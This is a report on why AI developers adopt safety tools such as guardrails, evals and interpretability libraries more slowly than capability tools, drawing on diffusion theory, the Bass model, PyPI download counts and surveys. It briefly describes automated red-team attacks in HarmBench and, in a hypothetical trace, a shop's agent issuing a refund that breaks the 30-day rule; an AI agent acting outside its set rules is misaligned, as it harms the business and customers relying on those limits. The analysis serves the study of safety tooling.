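# Why AI developers adopt safety tools more slowly than capability tools

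## What counts as a safety tool, and how new tools spread

AI safety tools are programs that developers use to test, monitor, filter or explain the behaviour of AI systems. Many are free to download, and some of the best known come from companies such as Meta, Google and Microsoft. Developers still adopt them more slowly than programs that make an AI system more capable, and many never use them. Researchers have studied similar behaviour in vaccination, flood insurance and computer security, where people also put off getting available and fairly cheap protection. The subject therefore involves both AI engineering and the study of how innovations spread, a branch of sociology and marketing that goes back to research on hybrid seed corn in Iowa in the 1940s.

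### Safety tools and capability tools

In this report, a safety tool is software whose main use is to find, explain, prevent or report harmful or unintended behaviour of an AI system. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model that reads the messages between a user and a chatbot and flags text in categories such as violent crime or self-harm. Google's ShieldGemma does much the same. Both are guardrails, which are filters that check a model's inputs or outputs while it runs. HarmBench tests a model before launch by running automated attacks that try to make it produce harmful text and measuring how often they succeed. Safety tools also include fairness toolkits, which are libraries that measure or reduce differences in how a model treats groups of people. Tools for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, count too. This study requires access to the model's weights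 (the numbers it learned in training) or its activations (the values it computes as it runs).

A capability tool is software whose main use is to make an AI system do more, or do it faster or more cheaply. LangChain connects a language model to search engines, databases and other programs so it can carry out a task in several steps. vLLM lets a server answer more requests at once. Largely the same people might adopt LangChain, vLLM or Llama Guard. They are practitioners, meaning people who build or run AI systems as a job, as opposed to safety researchers.

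The distinction between safety tools and capability tools is least clear for evaluations. An evaluation, or eval, is a repeatable test of a model or product; an offline eval runs on a fixed test set and an online eval on live traffic. The same eval program can check whether a shop's chatbot quotes the right refund period and, with only the questions changed, whether it gives advice on self-harm. Tracing also serves both purposes. It records each step, model call and tool call of a running system (vendors also call this observability), and an engineer can inspect the record to find out why an agent is slow or why it deleted a customer's files.

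Whether an error is a safety problem can depend on where the tool is used. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, mention speech-to-text tools in medicine that put imagined treatments, racial commentary and violent rhetoric into patients' records. An invented sentence is dangerous in a hospital record, but in the transcript of a sales call it would be a quality defect. They conclude that nobody can assure the safety of an AI system without considering its intended use, so it seems that nobody can perfectly separate safety tools from other tools by reading their documentation.

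Their paper came out of a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. It includes a long list of safety tools for open models, sorted by hazard and by stage of work, from preparing data to monitoring a live product. The list leaves out alignment methods, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, because most of them are not specific to safety. That is sensible, since the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests also teaches it to follow ordinary instructions, which is a large part of what customers pay for. Deciding a tool's "main use" is still a judgement, though, and an eval library can gain users without anyone doing more safety work.

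### From hearing of a tool to using it well

Saying that developers "use" a tool can mean that they know it exists, have tried it once, have installed it in a project, run it regularly in real work, or run it regularly and also understand the results well enough to act on them. Adoption here means regular use in real work.

Everett Rogers, the American sociologist who wrote *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), drew similar distinctions. *Planned Behavior Change* (Harder and Warner, 2009) summarises his account in five steps: a person learns of an innovation, forms an opinion of it, decides for or against it, puts it to use, and later confirms or reverses the decision. Reversal matters a good deal for software, because a team can stop looking at a tool's output years before anyone removes the tool from the project.

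A tool's measured adoption rate depends heavily on which step is counted. Suppose 800 of 1,000 practitioners know of a tool, and half the people drop out at each step after that. Then 400 try it, 200 install it, 100 use it regularly and 50 use it well. A survey that counts awareness could report 80% adoption, while one that counts regular use could report 10%. Package downloads measure installation, often by automated systems, and survey answers depend on what respondents take "use" to mean.

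Competent use is the hardest step to measure. In Drug Abuse Resistance Education (DARE), an American programme, police officers teach schoolchildren to resist pressure to take drugs. In a 1987 sample of 84 police departments running the programme, 34% did not teach all 17 lessons, but an ordinary count would have listed them all as adopters. An AI team that runs a safety benchmark once, gets a good score and never reads the failures would similarly be counted as an adopter.

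### Why preventive innovations tend to spread slowly

The share of people who have adopted an innovation usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. A few people start, then adoption speeds up as others copy them, and it slows once most of those who will ever adopt have done so. Rogers divided the population by how early people adopt. *A model for ‘reverse innovation’ in health care* gives the first three groups as innovators (2.5%), early adopters (13.5%) and the early majority (34%). The late majority and the laggards make up the rest.

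In Rogers's theory, the steepness of the S-curve depends on five attributes of the innovation as potential adopters perceive it. Relative advantage is how much better the innovation is than what it replaces. Compatibility is how well it fits people's experience, needs and values. Complexity is how hard it is to understand and use, and trialability is how far people can test it before committing. Rogers called the fifth attribute observability, meaning how easily others can see the results, but "visible results" is a safer name because software vendors use "observability" for tracing. Harder and Warner report that relative advantage and compatibility have the most influence.

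Free safety software should do well on trialability, but it is weaker on relative advantage and visible results. A developer who tries an agent framework may be able to show colleagues a working demonstration the same day, such as an agent booking a flight. Adding a good guardrail leaves the product looking the same or slightly worse, since guardrails add delay and sometimes block harmless messages.

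Guardrails are an example of what Rogers called a preventive innovation, something a person adopts now to lower the chance of a bad event later. Burglar alarms and low-salt diets are standard examples. When such an innovation works, the bad event doesn't happen. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, Rogers (2002) argued that these innovations spread rather slowly, partly because the reward for adopting them comes late. The paper is about addiction, and in it Rogers used the general theory of diffusion to derive strategies for prevention campaigns. He explained why preventive innovations spread slowly more than he measured how much slower they are.

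Computer security offers a closer comparison. *Information security management in ICT and non-ICT sector companies* (Mirtsch, Blind and colleagues, 2021) treats ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, as a preventive innovation. It cites 36,362 valid certificates worldwide, against nearly 900,000 for ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. This gap overstates how much being preventive slows adoption, because ISO 9001 dates from 1987 and ISO/IEC 27001 from 2005, and the environmental standard ISO 14001, which is surely preventive too, has over 300,000 certificates.

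None of the 152 firms in a Cypriot survey that Mirtsch and colleagues cite had the certificate, and a major reason was that firms could not measure the benefits in money. Their doubt was reasonable. Of three studies that looked for a financial gain among certified companies, two found none, with samples of 32 and 25 firms. The third covered 111 listed American firms and found that share prices reacted positively to the announcement of certification.

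There is also evidence against Rogers. Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen (2023), in *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, surveyed 284 people in central Finland about renting a solar panel in a solar park or switching to a solar electricity contract. The preventive side of solar power, its help against climate change, predicted a stronger intention to sign up, although the researchers had expected it to put people off. It was a better predictor than relative advantage (standardised coefficients of 0.22 and 0.18), and the other four attributes had no statistically significant effect.

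The result is a reason not to assume that prevention is always a handicap, but it does not generalize far. The survey reached respondents through the electricity company's own website and measured what they intended to do, not what they did. The contract's basic fee was also only about €4 a month. Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen themselves suggest that customers also get an immediate benefit, the knowledge that they are using renewable power.

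DARE is the more striking exception, because people actually adopted it. It began in Los Angeles in 1983 and reached more than 25 million schoolchildren within about ten years, though evaluations found only small effects on drug use. Schools did not pay for it, since federal money came through the police. In mid-1989, more than half of Americans told pollsters that drugs were the country's most important problem. Parents could also see a police officer in the classroom, whether or not the lessons prevented drug use. So a preventive innovation can spread quickly, even if it has little effect, when somebody else pays, the public is frightened and adoption is visible.

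### The Bass model

The marketing scholar Frank Bass turned the S-curve into an equation in 1969:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted at time t, and 1 − F is the share who have not. The coefficient p is the rate at which the remaining people adopt without copying anyone, for instance because they saw an advertisement. The coefficient q is the strength of imitation, whose effect grows as more people adopt. At the start F is zero, so all adoption comes from p. Later most adoption comes from imitation, the qF term, and growth eventually slows because few people are left to adopt.

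New adoptions per year reach their peak when F = (q − p)/2q, and the time of that peak is

t = ln(q/p)/(p + q).

Published applications of the model, mostly to consumer durables, give average values of about p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year. The ratio q/p is then 12.7, and dividing its natural logarithm, 2.54, by p + q = 0.41 puts the peak at about 6.2 years. Halving both coefficients leaves the ratio unchanged but halves the divisor, so everything takes twice as long and the peak comes at about 12.4 years. If only q falls by half, as one might expect where nobody can see the results of adopting, the peak comes at about 8.4 years.

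These averages are only starting values. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications from 15 articles and related the coefficients to the type of innovation, the country and the method of estimation. Software that a developer can install in a few minutes may well spread much faster than refrigerators did.

With the average values, 33% of eventual adopters have adopted after five years, compared with 12% when both coefficients are halved. After ten years the figures are 81% and 33%. After twenty, the slower product has reached 81% and the faster one has nearly finished. A large gap midway can therefore close by the end. Age alone can also produce a gap. If two tools are equally attractive but one is five years old and the other is two, the model predicts that 33% of eventual adopters have adopted the older tool and 9% the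 newer one. And because F is a share of *eventual* adopters, you can't tell from current use alone whether a tool is spreading slowly or only a few people will ever want it.

Later researchers have also let p be negative, to describe products that people avoid when few others have them. An eval format that no other company uses might be one example. With p = −0.02 and q = 0.38, the product doesn't spread until some outside push raises adoption above 0.02/0.38, or about 5% of the market. After that, adoption can keep growing through imitation.

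### Who pays and who benefits

The Bass model describes the pace of adoption but doesn't explain why a particular firm holds back. A simple calculation illustrates one possible reason. Suppose a safety tool is free to download but costs a firm $20,000 a year, nearly all of it in engineers' time. The tool cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million harm from 5% to 2%, an expected benefit of $30,000 a year. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the benefit exceeds the cost by $10,000 a year, so the tool is worth using.

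Now suppose the firm bears only 40% of the harm, because the rest falls on its users or on strangers. Its own expected gain is $12,000. It declines because using the tool would leave it $8,000 worse off. It would accept only if the cost fell below $12,000 or its share of the harm rose above two thirds. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. Capability tools rarely have this problem, because the firm that pays for a faster product also collects the revenue from it.

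A firm that bears the whole harm may also decline, because of the delayed reward that Rogers describes. If the $30,000 arrives three years after the spending and the firm discounts the future at 20% a year, the benefit is worth about $17,400 today, which is less than the cost.

Or the firm may not believe the figures, which it cannot confirm from its own record alone. In a given year, 95 of every 100 firms without the tool suffer no harm, compared with 98 of every 100 firms with it. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need to follow nearly 600 firms of each kind for a year to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

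A developer's refusal to adopt a safety tool therefore looks the same from outside whether the cause is an externality, impatience or disbelief. Observers can tell these causes apart only by seeing what changes the developer's decision.

### Six candidate explanations

Six explanations for the slow adoption of AI safety tools are worth testing. They can be true together, but they predict different things.

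1. The tools do not do the job, and practitioners are right to leave them alone. François and colleagues found that content filters mostly handled English text in chatbots, that few tools monitored safety after launch, and that model users could find benchmarks hard to run. They also cite research from the World Privacy Forum, which found faulty or discredited metrics in many tools from the OECD's catalogue for trustworthy AI. Their list of gaps reflects the judgement of the participants in 2024 and early 2025, and Mozilla and Columbia, which paid for the meeting, went on to launch a project that builds open safety tools. If poor quality is the cause, people who try the tools should abandon them, experts should be among the first to do so, and use should climb when the tools improve even if nothing else changes.

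2. The benefit goes to others. François and colleagues describe a tension between developers' performance goals and the safety needs of people outside the company. On this view better tools would change little. Use should rise when the developer's share of the harm rises, through liability, fines or the demands of large customers, and tools that also catch the bugs customers complain about should spread well ahead of tools that protect only strangers.

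3. The benefit is invisible. Then even firms that would pay for the whole harm should hold back. Use should jump after a well-publicised accident, and a tool that shows its users what it caught should do better than an equally effective one that works in silence.

4. Use takes extra effort. François and colleagues report that a lack of common standards lengthens development time, and that many tools duplicate one another or do not work together. The test here is the default, meaning what happens when the practitioner chooses nothing. If effort is the obstacle, then switching a tool on by default, or putting its results on a screen that engineers already have open, should raise use sharply without changing anybody's beliefs or incentives. A big response to such a small change would count against the externality explanation, at least for that tool, because it would mean that the firm's own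 benefit was enough to keep the tool running once the effort had gone.

5. Nobody owns the task, or nobody has the skill. Use should then follow staffing. Of two firms with the same product and the same exposure to harm, the one with a person responsible for safety testing should use the tools and the other should not. A default would get the tool installed at the second firm too, but its warnings would pile up unread.

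6. The gap is partly an artefact of measurement. François and colleagues point out that most closed models, which developers reach over the internet through the provider's interface, come with some safety mechanisms built in, such as content filters. A practitioner who has installed nothing may still be working behind a guardrail. Others write their own tests, which appear in no download count. A comparison may also set a two-year-old safety library against a five-year-old agent framework, or a specialist interpretability library against something that nearly every developer needs. If this explanation is right, the gap should change size from one measure to another, and it should shrink once researchers count built-in and home-made tools and compare products of similar age and purpose. It needs checking first, because the other five can only account for whatever gap is left.

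## What package downloads show about the gap

Most AI software written in Python reaches developers through the Python Package Index (PyPI), a free public registry. A developer types a command such as "pip install langchain" and PyPI sends the files. PyPI's download logs are public, so anyone can compare downloads of a guardrail and an agent framework without relying on a vendor's survey. But the logs only count installations, so they don't show whether developers use a package regularly.

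*ADK Arena* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports download counts, collected in April 2026, for 51 Python frameworks for building AI agents. LangChain had 233.1 million downloads in a month, more than the next four frameworks combined. The top five accounted for about 92% of all downloads based on the figures in the paper's table, although the paper gives their share as over 93%.

The table below compares some of these frameworks with safety tools. The other counts come from three websites that republish PyPI's figures for each package, on pages such as pepy.tech's *nemoguardrails*, PyPI Stats' *llamafirewall* and DepScope's *transformer-lens* (2026). DepScope gives weekly counts, which are multiplied by 30/7 to get monthly figures. The ratios use the LangChain count nearest in date, which is 233.1 million for March to June 2026, 170.0 million for September (from pepy.tech) and 159.0 million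 for November and December (from pepy.tech's *langchain* page).

| Package | Main use | Downloads in 30 days | Date (2026) | LangChain downloads for each one | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | building agents | 233.1 million | April | 1 | Huang and colleagues |
| LangSmith | tracing and evaluation | 77.4 million | May | 3 | PyPI Stats |
| LangGraph | building agents | 61.4 million | November | 2.6 | pepy.tech |
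| PydanticAI | building agents | 23.4 million | April | 10 | Huang and colleagues |
| SHAP | explaining predictions | 14.3 million | March | 16 | DepScope |
| Inspect | evaluation | 3.7 million | about September | 46 | pepy.tech |
| DeepEval | evaluation | 3.6 million | April | 65 | DepScope |
| NeMo Guardrails | guardrail | 479,000 | December | 330 | pepy.tech |
| LLM Guard | guardrail | 267,000 | about June | 870 | pepy.tech |
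| Pydantic AI Shields | guardrail | 247,000 | about June | 950 | pepy.tech |
| Guardrails AI | guardrail | 234,000 | April | 1,000 | DepScope |
| TransformerLens | mechanistic interpretability | 83,000 | April | 2,800 | DepScope |
| SAELens | mechanistic interpretability | 78,000 | May | 3,000 | DepScope |
| LlamaFirewall | guardrail | 6,300 | May | 37,000 | PyPI Stats |

Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing language models, and TransformerLens and SAELens help researchers study a model's internal computations. The fairness toolkit Fairlearn is not included because its download count has no date. The *Package Usage* page on code.gouv.fr lists 157,991 downloads a month, probably from about 2024.

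Comparing LangChain's April downloads with NeMo Guardrails' December downloads would give a ratio of 490 to 1, instead of 330 to 1 when the dates match.

LangChain is also an extreme comparison. The median framework in Huang and colleagues' table, MetaGPT, had 42,000 downloads a month. Every safety tool in the table above except LlamaFirewall has more than that, and NeMo Guardrails would have ranked 17th out of 51. This comparison favors the safety tools, since the table above has only fairly well-known ones, while Huang and colleagues included many obscure academic frameworks. Still, it shows that the gap is among the most downloaded tools. A handful of agent frameworks have tens of millions of downloads a month, while no guardrail library in the table above reaches half a million.

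### Whether capability packages grew faster

In the Bass model, a large gap midway through adoption can later close, so growth matters as well as levels. Ecosyste.ms' *sae-lens* page shows 2,577 downloads of SAELens in a month in mid-2024. The count was 16,800 by spring 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword* page, and about 78,000 by May 2026, a 30-fold rise in two years. LangChain's downloads rose 26-fold over nearly the same period, from 9.1 million at the end of May 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *langchain* page, to 233.1 million in April 2026.

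SAELens downloads started from a very low base because the first count came only about two months after the package's first release. From spring 2025, they grew 4.7-fold in roughly a year. That was close to the growth rate of LangChain downloads, which averaged about 5.4-fold a year.

DeepEval, a general evaluation library, grew faster than either. Its weekly downloads rose from 18,041 in July 2024 (Cloudsmith, *deepeval*) to 843,017 in April 2026 (DepScope), 47 times as many. They then fell by 29%, to 599,561 in late September (DepScope, *deepeval*, 2026). LangChain's downloads fell by about as much between April and November, while those of LangGraph, from the same company, rose by 37%.

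There are no 2024 download counts for the guardrail libraries, but the share of a package's all-time downloads that came in the latest quarter gives a rough idea of recent growth. That share was 28% for NeMo Guardrails and 16% for LangChain in late 2026. It was 30% for LLM Guard around June, even though its developers had released nothing new since May 2025.

Capability packages don't seem to have grown at a faster rate than safety packages over these two years, but similar growth rates don't close the gap. LangChain had about 3,500 downloads for every download of SAELens in mid-2024 and about 3,000 in spring 2026. The absolute difference grew from 9 million downloads a month to 233 million.

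Even LangChain's 26-fold growth depends on which of its packages one counts. LangChain Core contains the base components on which the other LangChain packages build, according to PyPI's *LangChain Core* page. DepScope's *langchain-core* page shows its downloads rising from 14 million a month in May 2024 to about 99 million a month two years later. This sevenfold rise is much slower than that of SAELens or DeepEval. It is hard to see how developers' use of LangChain could have grown nearly four times as fast as their use of its core.

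### What gets into a download count

PyPI doesn't display download counts on its project pages. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls them "highly inaccurate" and explains why. Pip, the standard installer, keeps a copy of what it has downloaded, so a developer who installs the same version in ten projects on one laptop normally counts once. Companies and universities also keep copies of PyPI, called mirrors. Copying packages to a mirror adds downloads, but PyPI doesn't count installs from the mirror. Some people also run scripts to inflate their packages' download counts.

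*PyPI in the face*, a talk by Estève, who spent ten years working on open-source Python at the French research institute Inria, gives the best account of how much this matters. Scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, has about 100 million downloads a month, and its website has 1.2 million unique visitors, or about 83 downloads per visitor. On one day in May 2025, more than half of the downloads came from computers running Amazon Linux, an operating system for Amazon's cloud. Only 10 to 15% were marked as coming from automated test runs, in which a server reinstalls everything and tests it each time someone changes the code. Estève makes what he calls a wild guess that the rest is mostly other automated cloud jobs.

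Downloads of old versions are another clue. The scikit-learn release with the most downloads in 2025 came out on Christmas Day 2021. Similarly, LangChain's long-outdated version 0.1.11 had 9.9 million downloads in the quarter to November 2026, or about 3.3 million a month, seven times the monthly total for all versions of NeMo Guardrails. Few people would choose that version by hand today, so most of these downloads probably come from automated systems with an old version number in a configuration file.

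A few heavy users can also change a download count a lot. Inspect had about 24 million downloads in one quarter but only 3.7 million in its last 30 days, down from an average of about 10 million in each of the two months before. It's more likely that one or two organisations changed how they install the software than that most of the people who test AI models stopped within weeks. If Inspect had stayed at 10 million a month, LangChain's lead over it would be about 17 to 1 instead of 46 to 1.

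Mirrors can account for more downloads of a small package than people do. When Estève looked at skore, a new companion to scikit-learn, in March 2025, only 642 of its 2,214 downloads came through pip or uv, the tools developers normally use. Three months later, pip and uv accounted for 72% of a larger total. The first count for SAELens, 2,577 a month soon after release, may also include much mirror traffic. If so, its real users grew more than 30-fold.

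Download counts also include dependencies, the packages that another package needs in order to run, because pip installs them automatically. LangSmith, a tool for inspecting AI systems, had 77.4 million downloads in May 2026, but that count doesn't show how many developers chose to use it. CERN's *langchain-core 1.2.25* page lists LangSmith among the packages that LangChain Core requires, so everyone who installs LangChain also gets LangSmith, even if they never record a trace. On a smaller scale, SAELens requires TransformerLens. If every SAELens download also triggered a TransformerLens download, that would account for 94% of TransformerLens's count.

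LangChain Core has fewer than half as many downloads as LangChain, even though LangChain requires it. Estève found the same pattern in the May 2025 downloads of scikit-learn (102 million) and joblib, which scikit-learn requires (87 million). One possible explanation is that pip sometimes downloads many versions of a package while searching for one compatible with the other packages. Differences between the websites that count downloads are too small to explain the LangChain case. For Transformers, a library for running AI models, pepy.tech's *transformers* page shows 149.6 million downloads a month, 20% more than the figure of about 124.6 million on PyPI Stats at roughly the same time.

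Events unrelated to interest in safety can also distort download counts. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026), an attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails AI on PyPI on 11 May 2026. Security researchers spotted it within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project. The figure in the table is from April, before the attack. A later fall could mean that developers had become wary of that package.

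Estève concludes that comparing two packages by their downloads is misleading, which seems right for small differences. LangChain, however, has 330 times as many downloads as NeMo Guardrails. If LangChain had 83 downloads for each real user, like scikit-learn's 83 per website visitor, and NeMo Guardrails had exactly one, LangChain would have only about four times as many users. That assumption is extreme, because companies reinstall guardrails automatically too, and many scikit-learn users don't visit its website in a given month. The counts therefore support the claim that LangChain has many more users much better than they support any particular multiple.

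### Stars, dependent packages and repositories

The gap changes size from one measure to another, as the artefact explanation predicts. Huang and colleagues also recorded each framework's stars on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, where users star projects to bookmark or praise them. MetaGPT ranked second of the 51 frameworks by stars, with 67,500, but had only 42,000 downloads a month. Anthropic's software kit had 3,300 stars and 103.8 million downloads. Huang and colleagues think MetaGPT attracts research interest but isn't used in production. They see Anthropic's kit as invisible infrastructure that other packages rely on but few developers think to star.

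The Ecosyste.ms pages allow the same check between a capability tool, LangChain, and a safety tool, SAELens. In mid-2024 LangChain led SAELens by about 3,500 to 1 in downloads. It led by 82,076 to 53 in stars, or about 1,550 to 1, and by 1,062 to 2 in the number of other PyPI packages that depend on it, or about 530 to 1. The last ratio is imprecise, since one more package using SAELens would have cut it by a third. The gap is nearly seven times smaller in dependent packages than in downloads, but LangChain is still hundreds of times ahead.

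Research tools may have especially low download counts, because researchers often copy code straight from GitHub so that they can change it, and PyPI doesn't count those copies. In spring 2025 dictionary-learning, another library for the same kind of research as SAELens, had 253 GitHub stars and 194 downloads in the previous month.

Counting the projects that use a package measures adoption more closely than counting downloads, because automated nightly reinstalls of the same project don't raise the count. GitHub lists 279,700 repositories (project folders) that depend on LangChain, 50,000 for Anthropic's kit and 38,500 for LangGraph. The median framework has fewer than 200. But GitHub is slow to index newer packages. It showed no dependent repositories for Google's agent kit, while a search of public dependency files found 4,900 mentions of it.

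### Who could have used the tool

Apart from LlamaFirewall's, the largest ratios in the table belong to the two mechanistic interpretability libraries, but these ratios are the weakest evidence of neglect. Developers who build on closed models can't use either library on those models. PyPI's *SAE Lens* page describes the library as a tool to help researchers. The introduction on Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLens* page from mid-2024 calls mechanistic interpretability "a very young and small field". At 83 downloads per person, TransformerLens's monthly count would correspond to about 1,000 people, which may be a large part of such a field. Other libraries for this research have even fewer downloads. Ecosyste.ms' *pyvene* page shows 2,079 downloads a month in April 2025.

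SHAP, by contrast, explains the predictions of any machine-learning model, so a bank's data scientists can use it as well as researchers. Its 14.3 million downloads a month would have put it sixth among the 51 agent frameworks, ahead of LlamaIndex and CrewAI. The count had nearly doubled from the 7.5 million listed for May 2025 on ClickPy's *shap* page. So practitioners do install interpretability tools that work on the models they have, although the downloads may be automated installs on their servers.

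Guardrail libraries have many more potential users, but their download counts miss a common substitute. François and colleagues reported that most closed models come with some built-in safety mechanisms, such as content filters. A filter on the model provider's servers can check every request without the developer installing anything from PyPI. A company that relies on one adds nothing to NeMo Guardrails' count, and neither does a company that writes fifty lines of its own checking code. The counts therefore overrepresent developers who want more than the provider's filter, or who run an open model on their own machines and have no provider filter.

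A built-in filter replaces only part of what a guardrail library can do. It may catch a request for instructions to build a bomb, but it doesn't include the rules of a particular application, such as that a shop's agent must never refund more than $200 without approval or that a clinic's chatbot must not discuss doses. Relying on a filter that was already on is also different from adopting a tool, because the filter gives users some protection even if the developer never made a decision about it.

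The cleanest comparison in the table is between PydanticAI and Pydantic AI Shields, a set of guardrails that works only with that framework. Everyone who uses PydanticAI could use the add-on, so a difference in potential users can't explain why PydanticAI has about 95 times as many downloads. Part of the gap may come from other packages that install PydanticAI automatically, and developers can guard a PydanticAI agent in other ways. But automated installs may inflate the add-on's count too, since one version made up 86.5% of its downloads in a quarter. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that guardrail add-ons are a minority choice, without comparisons to LangChain.

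### What a fair denominator would be

A fair comparison would divide the number of products that use a safety tool by the number that could benefit from it. For guardrails, the second number is all live products that pass text between a language model and outside users. For mechanistic interpretability, it is all teams with access to a model's weights and a reason to study its internals. LangChain's downloads don't measure either of these.

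A researcher could start with the public repositories that depend on an agent framework, remove tutorials, homework and abandoned projects, and check each remaining product for a guardrail library, a provider's filter and home-made checks. Suppose that of 1,000 live products, 50 use a guardrail library, another 100 have only their own checks, and 600 more have only the provider's filter. The adoption rate for guardrail libraries is then 5%, and the share of products with no filter of any kind is 25%. The adoption rate is useful for tracking whether guardrail software is spreading, but subtracting it from 100% would greatly overstate how many products run unprotected.

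To be compared fairly, the tools also need to be of similar age. A repository shows only that the code includes a guardrail, not whether anyone reads the warnings or whether the company turned the guardrail off in the live product because it blocked too many customers. Many commercial products are in private repositories that outside researchers can't see, so evidence about those products has to come from the people who build them.

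## Agent developers: tracing is common, evaluation less so

Most surveys of people who build AI agents show that developers record what their agents do more often than they test whether the agents do it well, but the size of the difference varies between surveys. Most of the surveys come from companies that sell tracing or evaluation software, which benefit if readers think they need more of it.

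### How big the gap is

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* covers both tracing and evaluation. It draws on 1,340 responses to a public survey that ran from 18 November to 2 December 2025. LangChain makes an agent framework and also sells LangSmith, a tracing and evaluation product, which it advertises at the end of the report. About 63% of respondents worked in technology, and about half were at companies with fewer than 100 people.

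In its key findings, LangChain contrasts the 89% of respondents who had some form of observability for their agents with the 52% who had adopted evals. But the 52% includes only offline evals, so it leaves out anyone who tested an agent only on live traffic. Only 29.5% of respondents did no evaluation, so 70.5% did some, and the gap is about 19 percentage points instead of 37.

The last column of the table below is calculated from the other two columns and the share of respondents who had agents in production (57.3%). The calculation assumes that everyone answered every question.

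| Practice | All respondents | Agents in production | No agents in production (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some observability | 89% | 94% | 82% |
| Detailed tracing | 62% | 71.5% | 49% |
| Some evaluation | 70.5% | 77.2% | 62% |
| Offline evals | 52.4% | not reported | not reported |
| Online evals | 37.3% | 44.8% | 27% |

A team with ordinary error logs could presumably claim "some observability". Detailed tracing lets a team inspect each step and tool call, and 62% of respondents had it, fewer than the 70.5% who did some evaluation. Detailed tracing and offline evals are the more demanding versions of each practice, and detailed tracing was more common by about 10 points. Tracing is probably more common than evaluation among these developers, but by much less than the headline figures suggest.

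In the last column, about 27% of respondents with no agents in production apparently ran online evals, which is odd because online evals need live traffic. Some of these respondents may have had pilot users, and others may have understood "online evals" differently from LangChain.

A bigger problem is that LangChain's respondents may not be typical of agent developers. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) reports an August 2025 survey in which only 95 of 1,837 respondents, or 5%, had agents in production. Three months later, LangChain's figure was 57%. Agents can't have spread that fast, so the two companies must have reached very different people or meant different things by "production". Many of LangChain's respondents build on its own framework, which comes with LangSmith, so their tracing rate may be well above that of agent developers in general.

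### What a trace records

Engineers call each recorded step in a trace a span. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to refund an $80 order, and the shop only allows refunds within 30 days. The trace might contain these steps:

1. The program sends the customer's message and the shop's instructions to a language model. The span records the text, the name of the model, the time taken and the number of tokens (the fragments of words that models process and providers charge for).
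2. The model asks for the order record. The span records the request and the database's reply, that the order arrived 41 days ago.
3. The model asks the payment system to refund $80, and the payment system confirms.
4. The agent tells the customer that the money is on its way.

Every step worked technically, so the trace contains no errors. An engineer can see that the agent broke the refund rule only if they know the rule and happen to open this trace.

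Tracing software can record an agent's steps without a rule for judging its answers. Nearly every agent consists of model calls and tool calls, so a vendor can write the recording code once for all its customers. A developer who uses LangChain can switch on tracing with a few settings, without changing the agent. Teams that build agents from scratch have to add the recording code themselves, which takes longer but still doesn't require them to decide what a good answer is.

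Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* gives a sense of what traces show by themselves, using data from more than a thousand customers of the company's tracing software. In March 2026, 2% of these customers' model calls returned an error. Almost a third of those errors, 8.4 million, came from customers exceeding a model provider's rate limit. These figures imply more than a billion recorded calls that month. Software can count rate-limit errors because the provider sends back an error code, but no code marks a mistake such as a wrong refund, and nobody can read a billion calls to find one. The data can't show how common tracing is because it only includes customers who trace, and Datadog doesn't report how many of them run evals.

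Even teams with traces can struggle to follow them. Sekuj (2026), in *New Monte Carlo Research*, describes a survey of 260 engineers, architects and managers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Monte Carlo, which sells observability software, sponsored the survey. Only 47% of the engineers and architects said they could easily trace a failure end to end. They were more likely to learn of a failure from a customer complaint (52%) or manual work (42%) than from any automated detection.

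### What an eval requires

An eval of the refund agent has to include the judgement missing from the trace. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, explains how to build one.

The developer first needs test cases. One could consist of the customer's message and a test database in which the order arrived 41 days ago. Anthropic recommends also including cases where the agent should do the opposite, such as an order that arrived 20 days ago. If the agent should refuse the refund in every test case, an agent that refuses everybody gets a perfect score.

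Each test case needs a definition of a good answer. Here it might be that the database shows no refund and the customer hears the correct reason. Defining a good answer can be hard. If the courier left the parcel with a neighbour for two weeks, somebody has to decide whether the 30 days start at delivery or when the customer received the parcel, and the shop may never have written a rule for this. Anthropic's standard is that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether the agent passed.

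A grader then applies the definition. It can be ordinary code, another language model or a person. Code is cheap to run and consistent, but it can reject correct answers that come in an unexpected form. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed such faults and ran the model in a less restrictive program. A language model can grade free text, such as the explanation to the customer, but somebody has to check its grades against an expert's.

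The developer also has to run each test several times. An agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a lucky result from a single run can look like an improvement. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only a 42% chance (0.75³) of passing three times in a row.

Finally, evals need upkeep. If the shop extends its refund period to 45 days, the first test case will start to fail an agent that behaves correctly. Anthropic found that it worked best for a dedicated team to maintain the shared eval software while product teams wrote most of the tests, but a start-up with three engineers can't copy that arrangement.

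Estimates of the total effort vary a lot. Anthropic thinks 20 to 50 simple tasks, taken from real failures, are enough to start with. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an interview study, describes a team that spent months on its first 40 or so test cases and another six months getting to about 100. Each case combined a working environment, a problem and its solution, so it was probably much harder to write than one of Anthropic's simple tasks.

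Effort is therefore a plausible explanation for the gap between tracing and evals. An externality is less plausible, because both practices mainly help the firm fix a product that its own customers complain about. Timing could also contribute, since a trace can help an engineer find a bug the same afternoon, whereas Anthropic points out that the costs of evals come first and the benefits build up later. The surveys can't separate the effects of effort and timing.

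### Why many teams rely on human review

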